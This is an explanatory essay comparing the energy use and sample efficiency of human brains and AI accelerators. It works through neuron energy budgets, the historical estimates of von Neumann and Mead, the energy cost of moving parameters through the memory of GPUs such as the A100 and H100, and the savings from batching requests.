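# Brains and Machines Compared: Energy Use and Learning from Few Examples

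## Brains, computers and two kinds of efficiency

Human brains and artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, both use energy and data to get better with experience. People who compare them usually find the brain far more efficient. Riaz (2026) gives a popular version of this claim in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power...*, where he writes that the brain recognises letters, works out what they mean and keeps up a train of thought on about 20 watts, roughly what a light bulb needs, while AI can need vast computing infrastructure to reproduce even a small part of that. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) make a more scholarly version of the claim in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, writing that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. People make a similar claim about data,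 because a child learns to speak from far fewer words than developers feed to a language model, a program that learns to produce text by predicting it.

Judging the claim takes some vocabulary from neuroscience and some from computing, and a decision about what "efficiency" means.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Short branches, the dendrites, collect signals from other neurons, and a longer fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep electrically charged atoms at different concentrations inside and outside, which creates a small voltage across the membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse about a thousandth of a second long that runs down the axon.

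The axon ends at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. A spike arriving there can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. The size of this effect is called the synapse's strength. This strength changes with the activity of the neurons on either side, and neuroscientists consider such changes one of the main mechanisms of learning and memory.

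This account leaves out a good deal. A 2020 report on the brain's computing power from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving lists other channels that may matter, including chemicals that act on whole groups of neurons, direct electrical connections, and the brain's non-neuronal cells. The report also says that understanding of how brains process information is extremely limited. For example, biologists have had a map of the connections between the worm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

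The number of neurons in a human brain is disputed. The usual figure, 86 billion, comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that four brains can support only a range for the male average, from about 73 to 99 billion, and that a later study of five elderly women, using the same method, pointed to 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), whose laboratory made the lower count, defended the familiar figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* but recommended caution in using it. The dispute matters little for a comparison with machines, since the whole range spans less than a factor of two.

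The number of synapses is much less certain. Coefficient Giving puts it at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion in all. Synapses are hard to count because they are a few hundred millionths of a millimetre across, are visible only with an electron microscope, and begin to decay soon after death. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* reports a measured average of 164 trillion in five young men, for the brain's folded outer sheet alone. Any estimate based on the number of synapses carries this tenfold uncertainty.

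### Parameters, tokens and accelerators

An artificial neural network borrows the idea of many simple units with adjustable connections but leaves out most of the biology. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a parameter, adds up the products, and passes on a result that depends on the sum. A parameter is an adjustable number, loosely comparable to the strength of a synapse, and large models have billions or more. Multiplying one input by one parameter and adding the product to a running total is called a multiply-accumulate (MAC). Modern AI relies on treating a synapse's release of chemicals as a multiplication of two numbers, which Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, calls "undoubtedly reductive".

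*Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that multiply-accumulates, which make up most of the work in a neural network, are easy to run in parallel because the products do not depend on one another. Chip designers use this parallelism in accelerators, which are chips that do many multiply-accumulates at once. The best-known kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which Nvidia and others first designed for drawing images on screens.

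Language models handle text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. Training begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. An algorithm compares the predictions with the real text and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Shorter rounds of training then fit the model to particular uses, such as answering questions. Inference comes after training, when the developer runs copies of the trained model, usually with the parameters fixed, to answer people's requests.

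A person can act on a new fact within seconds of hearing it and, as Olin-Ammentorp notes, needs no separate phases for learning and use. This complicates any comparison of energy use, because the energy a brain uses in a day includes the energy it spent learning that day, while the energy a language model uses to answer one question does not include the energy used to train it.

### Joules, watts and orders of magnitude

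A joule is an amount of energy, about what it takes to lift an apple one metre. A watt is a rate of one joule per second, so a brain that runs on 20 watts uses 20 joules every second. Electricity companies bill for energy in watt-hours. One watt-hour is the energy that one watt delivers in an hour, or 3,600 joules, and a 20-watt brain uses 480 watt-hours a day. Large data centres draw megawatts, or millions of watts.

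An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude is a factor of a thousand. Small and large quantities are easiest to write as powers of ten, such as 10⁹ for a billion and 10⁻⁹ for a billionth.

Which of two machines is more efficient depends on how much work each does as well as how much power it draws. People often compare only the power, quoting the hundreds of watts drawn by a single modern accelerator against the brain's 20. Olin-Ammentorp objects that this ignores how much each gets done in a second. A lorry burns more fuel per hour than a motorbike but may burn less for each tonne it delivers.

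### Energy efficiency and sample efficiency

Energy efficiency is useful work per joule, but "work" can mean a single operation (such as one multiply-accumulate or one spike arriving at one synapse), a word of text, or a whole job such as a finished report. Which system is more efficient can depend on which meaning is used. Suppose one chip uses half as much energy per operation as another, but its program needs ten times as many operations to reach the same answer. The first chip is twice as efficient per operation but uses five times as much energy per answer.

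Sample efficiency is how well a learner performs for a given amount of data or experience, or equivalently, how little data it needs to reach a given level of skill. The blog post *Brain Efficiency*, a long technical defence of the view that the brain is close to optimal, treats energy efficiency and sample efficiency as separate measures. An invented example shows why they have to be separate.

Suppose two programs learn to name birds in photographs. The first processes 10,000 photographs once each, and the second processes 1,000 photographs 100 times each. Both end up naming 90 per cent of new birds correctly. If processing a photograph once takes one joule, the first program uses 10,000 joules and the second 100,000. The second is therefore ten times more sample-efficient but ten times less energy-efficient. Which program is better depends on what is scarce. If each photograph takes a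 day in a marsh to get, the second is much better, but if photographs are free, it wastes 90,000 joules.

Use after training can change the ranking again. Suppose the first program uses two joules to name each bird and the second uses one. After 90,000 birds, both have used the same total energy, and from then on the second program is ahead on energy too. Anyone comparing them has to state whether they count training energy and, if so, over how many uses they spread it.

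### Where the claim comes from

The claim that brains use less energy than computers is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch compared nerve cells with the vacuum tubes of early computers and estimated that the cells were about a thousand times slower, but noted that they take far less energy to run. The best-known early version of the claim is by John von Neumann, the mathematician whose plan for a machine that keeps its program and data in the same memory shaped most later computers. Yale University invited him to lecture on the subject in the spring of 1956, but illness prevented it. His unfinished manuscript came out in May 1958, after his death, according to *Von Neumann Silliman lectures* in the history-of-mathematics archive MacTutor.

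Von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, assumed that the brain uses about 10 watts and has about 10 billion neurons, which gives 10⁻⁹ watts per neuron. A vacuum tube used 5 to 10 watts and a transistor of the time about a tenth of a watt, so he concluded that these components used 10⁸ to 10⁹ times as much power as a neuron. They were also 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster. A neuron needs roughly a hundredth of a second to recover before it can respond normally again, while tubes and transistors needed a millionth of a second or less. Dividing the power ratio by the speed ratio, he estimated that the brain performs about 10⁴ times as many elementary actions for the same energy.

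Von Neumann was cautious about the result. He pointed out that the division is fair only if many slow parts can do the work of a few fast ones, and that some calculations have steps that must wait for earlier steps. He also concluded that efficient brains would do many things at once, while efficient computers would tend to do one thing after another. His conclusion about computers has not held, at least in AI, where accelerators get their efficiency from doing a huge number of simple operations at once, as he expected brains to do.

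In 1990, Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, redid the comparison using operations instead of components. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, he wrote that a typical microprocessor did 10 million operations a second on about one watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. He assumed that the brain had 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving about ten spikes a second, and ran on a few watts. That makes 10¹⁶ operations a second at around 10⁻¹⁶ joules each, a billionth of the energy the chip used per operation. Mead expected digital technology to become 100 times more efficient before it reached physical limits, but a computer would still need 10 megawatts to do as many operations per second as one brain.

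Mead attributed the difference to how engineers put transistors together, not to anything special about living tissue. He estimated that within ten years, switching a single transistor would use about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, not far from what a synapse uses. Charging the wires between transistors raised energy use by a factor of about 100, and building each operation out of thousands of transistors that only switched between 0 and 1 raised it by a further factor of about 10,000. He thought chips could avoid much of this waste by computing directly with the physics of the transistor and keeping their data close by. He called such designs "neuromorphic systems", and the field still uses the name.

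The brain's billionfold advantage in efficiency looks less secure now. Coefficient Giving judges that a synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spike a second on average, well below the ten Mead assumed, partly because the brain's energy supply could not support more. At that rate, with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and a power of 20 watts, the brain's lead over Mead's 1990 microprocessor falls to between 50,000 and 5 million times. That is still enormous, but the comparison is with a general-purpose chip from 1990, and accelerators have since become far more energy-efficient.

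The data half of the claim is harder to date. *Neuromorphic Engineering* (Mead, 2022) recounts one turning point, a 2012 contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The winning neural network, AlexNet, learned from 1.2 million images and made errors on 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Even 1.2 million images were too few, and the network tended to memorise them. Its designers enlarged the set 2,048-fold with shifted and mirrored copies, which required extra computing but no new photographs, much as the second bird-naming program does. Developers concluded from the win that more data and more computing would bring better results, and the amounts of both have grown ever since.

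For most of this history, nobody could compare brains and machines on the same job. Olin-Ammentorp observes that the brain's superior efficiency long seemed obvious because machines could not use language or recognise images as people did, however much energy they used. At the end of 2026, AI systems hold conversations, write reports, and often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades.

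## Where the brain's 20 watts go

Comparing a brain with a machine on the same job requires knowing what each uses its energy for. A brain gets almost all of its energy from glucose, a sugar in the blood, and stores hardly any. Even a brief interruption of the supply can lead to seizures, loss of consciousness and the death of neurons (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025, *The metabolic costs of cognition*).

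### From sugar to ion pumps

To use the energy in glucose, neurons must first make ATP (adenosine triphosphate), which carries energy to wherever the cell needs it. A chain of chemical reactions breaks down each glucose molecule and makes about 30 molecules of ATP, and most of this yield depends on oxygen. Splitting one ATP molecule releases about 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

Much of the ATP goes to the sodium–potassium pumps, which maintain the steady voltage across a neuron's membrane, called the resting potential. For each ATP molecule, a pump moves three sodium ions (electrically charged sodium atoms) out of the neuron and two potassium ions in. Ions constantly leak back, so the pumps have to work even when the neuron is silent.

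Signals let more sodium into neurons. A spike lets it in along the whole axon, and when the spike reaches an excitatory synapse, which pushes the next neuron towards firing, sodium enters that neuron too. None of this uses ATP at the time. Cells use ATP afterwards, when pumps push the sodium back out and other proteins collect and repackage the chemicals released at the synapse. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, cites experiments in which a drug that stops the sodium pumps cut energy use by about half.

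### How researchers arrive at 20 watts

Researchers cannot measure the brain's power use directly, so they measure how fast it takes up glucose and convert that rate into watts. A common method is positron emission tomography (PET), in which a technician injects a slightly altered, radioactive form of glucose. Brain cells absorb it like ordinary glucose but cannot process it beyond the first steps, so it collects inside them and a scanner detects the radiation. Lennie uses a median figure of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute for the whole brain of a young adult. Burning 180 grams of glucose releases 2,801 kilojoules, according to *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020), so 77 milligrams a minute comes to about 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts.

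That is the energy in the fuel, and the same paper calculates that only 1,235 of the 2,801 kilojoules reach ATP. It puts the usable power of a human brain at 9.6 watts. A newer estimate by Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, is lower, at 6.2 watts of ATP. Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency*, break that estimate down: the brain takes up 17.0 watts of glucose, but leaves about 11 per cent of that unburned and loses another 8.9 watts as heat.

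The brain uses about 20 watts of fuel, but its working parts run on 6 to 10 watts. A chip's power rating counts only electricity, not the energy lost when a power station made that electricity from fuel. Comparing the brain's 20 watts of sugar with a chip's electrical watts arguably makes the brain look two or three times less efficient than it is.

### What a spike costs

An energy budget divides the total among the cell's activities. Most later budgets build on Attwell and Laughlin (2001), who used anatomy and physiology to estimate how much ATP a cell needs to undo each step in sending a signal, then multiplied by how often the step happens. Their estimates are for rodent grey matter, the tissue that holds the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses, and assume that each neuron fires four times a second. They estimated that spikes took 47 per cent of the energy for signalling,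 the effects of spikes on receiving neurons 34 per cent, resting potentials 13 per cent and the recycling of glutamate, the main excitatory chemical, 3 per cent.

Later work found that synapses use more energy than spikes, reversing the order in the 2001 budget. That budget based its estimate of the energy used by spikes on the giant axon of the squid, which wastes more sodium than vertebrate axons, as *Synapses* explains. Measurements show that a mammalian spike lets in only about 25 per cent more sodium than the theoretical minimum, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that the 2001 budget also probably underestimated how often spikes trigger the release of chemicals, and therefore how much energy synapses use. Revised budgets, still at four spikes a second, give about 44 per cent of grey-matter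 energy to synapses, 16 per cent to spikes and 40 per cent to resting potentials and general upkeep.

Lennie, then a neuroscientist at New York University, adapted the 2001 figures to people. An average neuron in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has about 17,500 synapses on other neurons and 10 centimetres of axon within the grey matter. He calculated that each of its spikes uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, or roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. Just over half of this energy pumps sodium out of the receiving neurons, a third pumps it out of the axon, and the rest goes to the dendrites and to releasing and recycling neurotransmitters. A spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in a human as in a rat because human neurons are longer and have more synapses.

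Lennie assumed that half the synapses fail to respond to any given spike. Dividing the receiving neurons' share of the energy among the synapses that do respond gives about 140,000 ATP molecules per response, or a little over 10⁻¹⁴ joules. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) reaches the same order of magnitude using rounder numbers.

### Computation and communication

Levy and Calvert divide the energy by purpose, into communication and computation, instead of by cell process. In a commentary on their paper, Balasubramanian (2021) describes communication as moving information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, and computation as turning inputs into a different output. In Levy and Calvert's account, each neuron estimates something from its inputs and encodes the estimate in the time between its spikes. They therefore count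 as computation the energy that restores ions after excitatory currents have flowed into the neuron between one spike and the next. They count the energy for spikes, the resting potentials of axons and the recycling of chemical packets as communication.

By this definition, computation in the cortex uses about 0.1 watts and long-distance communication 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. The exact figures are uncertain; Levy and Calvert's first version (2020) gave 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20. They estimate that even 0.1 watts is about 10⁸ times what an ideal physical device would need.

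A further 27 per cent of the cortex's energy goes to synaptogenesis, the building and altering of synapses, which involves making membrane, extending the cell's internal scaffolding and carrying materials to the site. Levy and Calvert estimate that the cortex uses 5.0 watts of ATP, with 3.1 in grey matter and 1.9 in white matter, the long-range axons beneath it. Synaptogenesis's 27 per cent of that is about 1.3 watts. Adding the 3.5 watts for communication and 0.1 for computation gives 4.9 watts, close to the total.

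Balasubramanian takes the 27 per cent to mean that more than a quarter of the brain's energy goes to continued learning. That may be an overestimate, because some of this energy could go to replacing worn-out parts. Tonielli and colleagues estimate that keeping existing synapses in working order uses about 36 per cent of grey-matter energy. They assume that the energy needed for upkeep is proportional to membrane area, and they assign about 89 per cent of that area to synapses. Neither estimate directly measures how much energy a brain uses to learn something new.

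Lennie's energy budget looks very different from Levy and Calvert's mostly because he was answering a different question. He wanted to know how much energy a spike uses, so he included everything that follows from it, including the sodium that enters thousands of receiving neurons. Levy and Calvert count that sodium as computation by the receiving neuron. They also include white matter, which he left out, and count the resting potentials of axons as communication, whereas he listed all resting potentials separately. Both budgets include the energy used on the receiving side, and there they are closer than they look. Multiplying Lennie's energy per spike for the receiving side by his firing rate and the number of neurons in the cortex gives somewhat under 0.4 watts, which is several times Levy and Calvert's figure but still only a small part of what the cortex uses.

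Levy and Calvert count a synapse's release of chemicals as communication, so their 0.1 watts for computation is not the energy used by the brain's equivalent of a multiply-accumulate. Counting the whole synapse as computation would make computation's share much larger.

### How the energy supply caps the firing rate

Lennie used the cost of a spike to work out how often neurons can fire. The steps are simple arithmetic:

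1. Scans show that the resting cortex uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. For 475 grams of cortex, at 30 ATP per glucose molecule, that makes 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute.
2. Half of this, 1.7 × 10²¹, goes to the sodium–potassium pumps.
3. Maintaining the resting potentials of neurons and of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, takes 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for signals.
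4. Each spike costs the pumps 2.2 billion ATP molecules, and the cortex has 19 billion neurons. Dividing by both, and by 60 seconds, gives an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second.

An average neuron can therefore fire about once every six seconds. Some neurons fire much faster when active. Lennie counted 10 spikes in a fifth of a second as a strong signal. At that rate, the energy supply can support only 1 neuron in 312 at a time, even if all the others are silent.

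The weak point is the third step, which subtracts one large, uncertain number from another. Lennie reported that published values for the pumps' share range from 40 to 60 per cent, and over that range his cap varies from 0.02 to 0.30 spikes a second, although he wrote that no single source of error has a large effect on the result. Setting every uncertain value to lower the energy per spike or raise the energy available increases the cap to 0.94. A looser limit is safer. On his best estimates, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 a second would take more than the whole body uses.

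The measured mean is about 0.7 spikes a second, more than four times Lennie's best estimate but below his most generous one. Part of the gap may arise because electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons fire too rarely to be detected, which would inflate some averages about tenfold.

Lennie's inputs could explain the rest of the gap. Rodent figures in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* put the energy needed to conduct a spike, excluding its effects at synapses, at about a third of the value he scaled up. Reducing his human figure by the same proportion raises the cap only to about 0.22. If the cortex also uses 0.50 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute and the pumps take 60 per cent of the ATP, both of which Lennie considered possible, the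 cap rises to 0.7. The measured rate is therefore compatible with his argument, though it leaves little energy to spare.

Energy may limit firing more tightly in larger brains. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. If a human neuron gets about as much energy as a rat neuron but uses three times as much per spike, it has to fire less often.

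### Sparse activity, unreliable synapses and short wires

When energy is tightly limited, brains that convey more information per spike have an advantage. One way to do this is sparse activity, in which only a small fraction of neurons are active at any time.

A small calculation shows why. Take 100 neurons, and suppose that a silent one uses 1 unit of energy and a strongly active one uses 100, which is roughly Lennie's ratio. Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles one yes-or-no question. If exactly one neuron is active, there are 100 possible patterns, which can carry 6.6 bits for 199 units of energy. If 50 are active, there are far more patterns, which can carry about 96 bits, but each pattern uses 5,050 units. Four active neurons carry about 22 bits for 496 units, the best ratio of the three: 4.4 bits per 100 units, against 3.3 for one neuron and 1.9 for fifty. Having fewer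 than four active is worse because the silent neurons use energy too. Lennie, citing a more careful analysis of the same kind, gives an optimum of about 3 per cent active.

Lennie calculated that if 3 per cent of neurons in each active region fired strongly, the brain's energy supply could keep less than 10 per cent of the cortex active at once. Energy therefore has to go to the regions needed for the current task, and he suggested that this is one reason people can attend to only so much at a time.

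Unreliable synapses also save energy. When a synapse fails to release its chemicals, the receiving neuron has no sodium to pump out. If synapses failed 80 per cent of the time, Lennie's cap would be 0.24 spikes a second, twice the cap at 20 per cent. The lost signals may matter little if a neuron adds up many inputs before it fires, and Levy and Calvert estimate that it takes 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic transmissions to make one fire. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* tested the idea in a simulated network that learned to recognise objects in images. Random release made the network more energy-efficient. The study measured energy use by the average strength of the synapses, so it supports the principle but doesn't show how much energy a real brain saves.

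Axons also use a lot of energy. The energy needed to send a spike down an unmyelinated axon, one without a fatty sheath, is proportional to the axon's surface area, so halving its diameter halves the energy. But thinner axons carry spikes more slowly. The average axon in the cortex is 0.3 thousandths of a millimetre across. On Lennie's figures, the axons in the grey matter of one human cortex are about 1.9 million kilometres long in total, five times the distance to the Moon, so even a small energy saving per millimetre makes a large difference overall.

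Longer connections also use more energy, and most connections in the brain are short. *Making BREAD* describes the layout as dense local wiring with a few long links, arranged so that any two neurons are only a few connections apart. Many of the long links run through white matter, where most axons have a fatty sheath and few ion channels. White matter makes up about half the brain but uses less energy than grey matter.

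### Why hard thinking costs so little extra

Spikes use a lot of energy, but Jamadar and colleagues conclude from a review of brain-imaging research that effortful, goal-directed tasks raise the brain's glucose use by only about 5 per cent above rest. *The restless brain* traces this observation to work by Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues more than 50 years earlier, and gives the increase as often less than 5 per cent.

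Energy use in particular regions can change much more than that. Lennie reports that glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50 per cent when a person goes from darkness to a rich flickering pattern. But the visual cortex is a small part of the brain, and while areas needed for a task become more active, others that are busy during rest become less so. The brain also does much that is unrelated to the task, such as maintaining resting potentials, repairing cells and consolidating memories. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), the brain uses "nearly as much energy" in front of the television after an exhausting day as it did during the day's work.

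The right figure for the energy used in an hour of hard thinking depends on what the figure is for. The brain uses about 20 watt-hours in that time, which is only about 1 watt-hour more than it would have used at rest. The person's whole resting body, including the brain, uses about 100 watt-hours.

The 1 watt-hour is the right figure for someone deciding whether to do a calculation in their head or on a computer, since their brain will be running either way. It is too low for judging the brain's design, because the baseline power maintains the synapses that hold the person's skills. Jamadar and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that a much less active brain would be slow to respond when a task arrived. Attributing all 20 watts to the task overstates its energy use, because during that hour the brain was also processing vision, keeping the body upright, controlling breathing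 and storing memories.

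## Where the energy goes in an AI chip

Like a brain, an AI chip uses more energy moving signals than computing with them. But a chip also has to move the model's parameters, because it stores them in one place and does arithmetic with them in another. Moving them uses a large part of the chip's energy, which explains why a chip is far more efficient when it serves many people at once.

### The journey of one parameter

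The best-known figures for the energy of single operations come from a 2014 talk by Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford University, whose table Vivienne Sze of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reproduces in a slide. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers with fractional parts used 3.7 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) and adding two used 0.9 pJ, so a multiply-accumulate, which combines the two operations, used 4.6 pJ. Reading a 32-bit number from a small memory on the same chip used about as much, 5 pJ. Reading it from the computer's main memory, on a separate chip, used 640 pJ, about 140 times as much as the multiply-accumulate.

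Chips have improved a great deal since 2014, but this ratio has not. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, list measured energy costs for the A100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2020. A parameter on such a chip typically takes up 16 bits, or two bytes. Its journey goes like this:

1. The parameter starts in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips sitting right beside the processor. The A100 has up to 80 gigabytes of it. Reading the parameter from there uses about 210 pJ.
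2. It then passes through the L2 cache, a 40-megabyte memory on the processor itself, which all the processor's cores share. Reading it from there uses about 75 pJ.
3. One core copies it into its own local memory, which holds 164 kilobytes. Reading it from there uses about 25 pJ.
4. An arithmetic unit uses the parameter in one multiply-accumulate, which takes 1.4 pJ.

Moving data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the arithmetic units uses about 310 pJ, or 220 times as much energy as the arithmetic itself. Reading from HBM alone uses 150 times as much as the arithmetic.

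*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the H100, the A100's successor, that work out at 187 pJ to read a 16-bit parameter from HBM and 1.04 pJ for a multiply-accumulate. Arithmetic takes about a quarter less energy than on the A100 and reading from HBM only about a tenth less, so the ratio between the two rose from 150 to 180.

Better memory chips can save only a limited amount of energy, because most of the energy used to read data is spent outside the memory. Of the 13.1 pJ that an A100 uses to read one bit from HBM, Karfakis and colleagues attribute 4.6 pJ to the memory and 8.5 pJ to carrying the bit across the processor. HBM4, the newest generation of memory, went into mass production in 2026. Micron says its version is over 20 per cent more power-efficient than the previous generation, HBM3E, according to Evertiq's *Micron begins volume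 shipment of HBM4 36GB 12H* (2026). *RPU* (2026) gives a figure of 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E, so a saving of that size would be roughly 0.6 pJ, or about 5 per cent of the A100's total for the read.

Delestrac, Miquel and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing GPU Energy Consumption in Data Movement and Storage*, estimated how much energy whole programs use to move and store data. They wrote small test programs that do almost nothing except read from or write to one level of an A100's memory, and used the chip's power sensor to work out the energy per access. Then they counted the accesses in real workloads, such as training a network that recognises images. Moving and storing data took up to 84 per cent of the chip's dynamic energy, the energy it uses above a constant background draw, and main memory took the largest share. They designed the method to give a lower bound. They also found that ignoring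 details such as how many threads read at once can overstate the energy of an access 15-fold, so any single figure per read depends on how well the program uses the memory.

The ratio of 220 also applies only if the chip uses a parameter once and then discards it. Good designs reuse parameters. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) describes how Google's accelerators pass numbers through a grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic units. The grid uses each fetched number more than 100 times, which cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold. But a chip can reuse a parameter only if it has other inputs to multiply by it, and a single person's request supplies few of those.

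### The von Neumann bottleneck

Most computers still follow von Neumann's plan, which keeps the memory separate from the processor. Instructions and data reach the processor through the connection between the two, which the computer scientist John Backus named the "von Neumann bottleneck" in 1977.

Moving data farther takes more energy because a chip sends a bit by charging a wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. *RPU* estimates 0.2 pJ per bit for each millimetre inside a memory chip. At that rate, moving a 16-bit parameter half a millimetre uses more energy than an A100 uses to do arithmetic with it. IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015) explains that switching memory cells takes little more energy than switching logic circuits, and that reading memory takes a lot of energy because the data has to be transferred between the cells and the outside.

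A processor doesn't have room for all its memory next to the arithmetic units. Its fast on-chip memory, SRAM, needs six transistors for every bit, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that SRAM cells have hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips. The H100 has 50 megabytes of L2 cache, while a fairly small language model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters needs 16 gigabytes, 320 times as much. HBM uses a denser kind of memory, DRAM, which manufacturers make on separate chips, so the system has to store the parameters there and move them to the processor.

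Reading data from memory takes time as well as energy. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold, but the speed of reading memory grew only 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). A language model writes one token at a time and needs all or a large part of its parameters again for each one. When a chip serves few users at once, its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data.

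In the brain, a synapse's strength is a physical property, such as how much chemical it releases or how strongly the receiving side responds. The size of the response to a spike reflects that strength, so the brain doesn't have to fetch a stored value. Sending the spike still takes a lot of energy. In Levy and Calvert's budget, communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation. But the brain only has to move the inputs, while a chip also has to move the parameters. In-memory and neuromorphic chips are designed to copy the brain's arrangement.

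### How much the synapses hold

The brain stores a large number of values where it uses them. Olin-Ammentorp estimates the amount by multiplying the number of synapses by the information in each one. Bartol and colleagues measured in 2015 how much synapses in rat brain tissue vary in size, and concluded that each could hold about 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish 26 different strengths. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would hold 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes, and 1,000 trillion would hold about 590 terabytes.

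The largest of the 170 accelerators that Olin-Ammentorp compared holds 288 gigabytes, so the brain's capacity is about 200 to 2,000 times greater. Nvidia's current flagship, the Rubin GPU, also has 288 gigabytes, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72 that hold about 21 terabytes each, so matching the brain's estimated capacity would take between 3 and 28 racks.

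The estimate is rough. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the 4.7 bits come from one region of a rat's brain. The 164 trillion synapses that researchers counted in the neocortex of young men would hold 96 terabytes, which favours the lower end of the range, although that count leaves out the rest of the brain. The estimate also measures capacity, which may be much larger than what a person has learned, since many synapses may duplicate one another or carry no useful information. But the estimate leaves out any information held in temporary electrical and chemical states.

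Even at the low figure, a brain that kept memory separate from processing would need far more power than the 20 watts it uses. Suppose a machine stored 100 trillion synaptic strengths in HBM and fetched each one whenever the corresponding synapse received a spike, about 0.7 times a second at the measured mean firing rate. It would have to move 330 trillion bits a second. At the H100's 11.68 pJ per bit, that would take about 3,800 watts before the machine did any arithmetic. With 1,000 trillion synapses, it would take 38,000 watts.

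### Sharing the cost between users

AI companies avoid most of this cost by batching, which means processing many users' requests together. The chip loads a parameter once, multiplies it by an input from each request, and only then moves on to the next parameter. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E(b) = (mb + k)/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy that each step uses however many requests there are, and m is the energy that each extra request adds. The formula simplifies to m + k/b. The requests share k between them, but each has to pay m in full.

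Figures from Vartziotis and colleagues can be used to estimate k and m for a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters on an H100. Loading the parameters means moving 128 billion bits at 11.68 pJ each, so k is about 1.5 joules. Each request needs 8 billion multiply-accumulates, which use 0.008 joules. It also needs its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation and can't be shared with other users. By their formula, a 1,000-token conversation with a model of this size fills about 0.59 gigabytes, and reading that from HBM uses 0.055 joules. So m is about 0.063 joules.

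The H100 can read up to 3.3 terabytes a second, so in the same example loading the parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds, and reading each user's KV cache adds 0.18 milliseconds. These times exclude arithmetic because it can overlap with the reading.

| Requests in the batch | Energy per token | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 J | 5.0 ms | 199 |
| 8 | 0.25 J | 6.3 ms | 159 |
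| 64 | 0.087 J | 16.3 ms | 61 |

Serving 64 people at once instead of one cuts the energy per token 18-fold, but each person's reply arrives about three times more slowly. Larger batches save little more, because the energy per token cannot fall below m, 0.063 joules. Batch size is also limited, since about 108 conversations would fill the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Filling a batch adds a further delay in practice, because requests arrive at random times and a company may have to hold some back.

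The example leaves out the chip's constant power draw and assumes that the memory always runs at full speed, but measurements support its conclusion. *The 1/W Law* (2026) fits a curve to the power that an H100 draws at different batch sizes. The power starts at about 300 watts for a single request and levels off at about 600. On this curve, the example's batch of 64 would draw at most twice the power of a batch of one, while producing about 20 times as many tokens per second.

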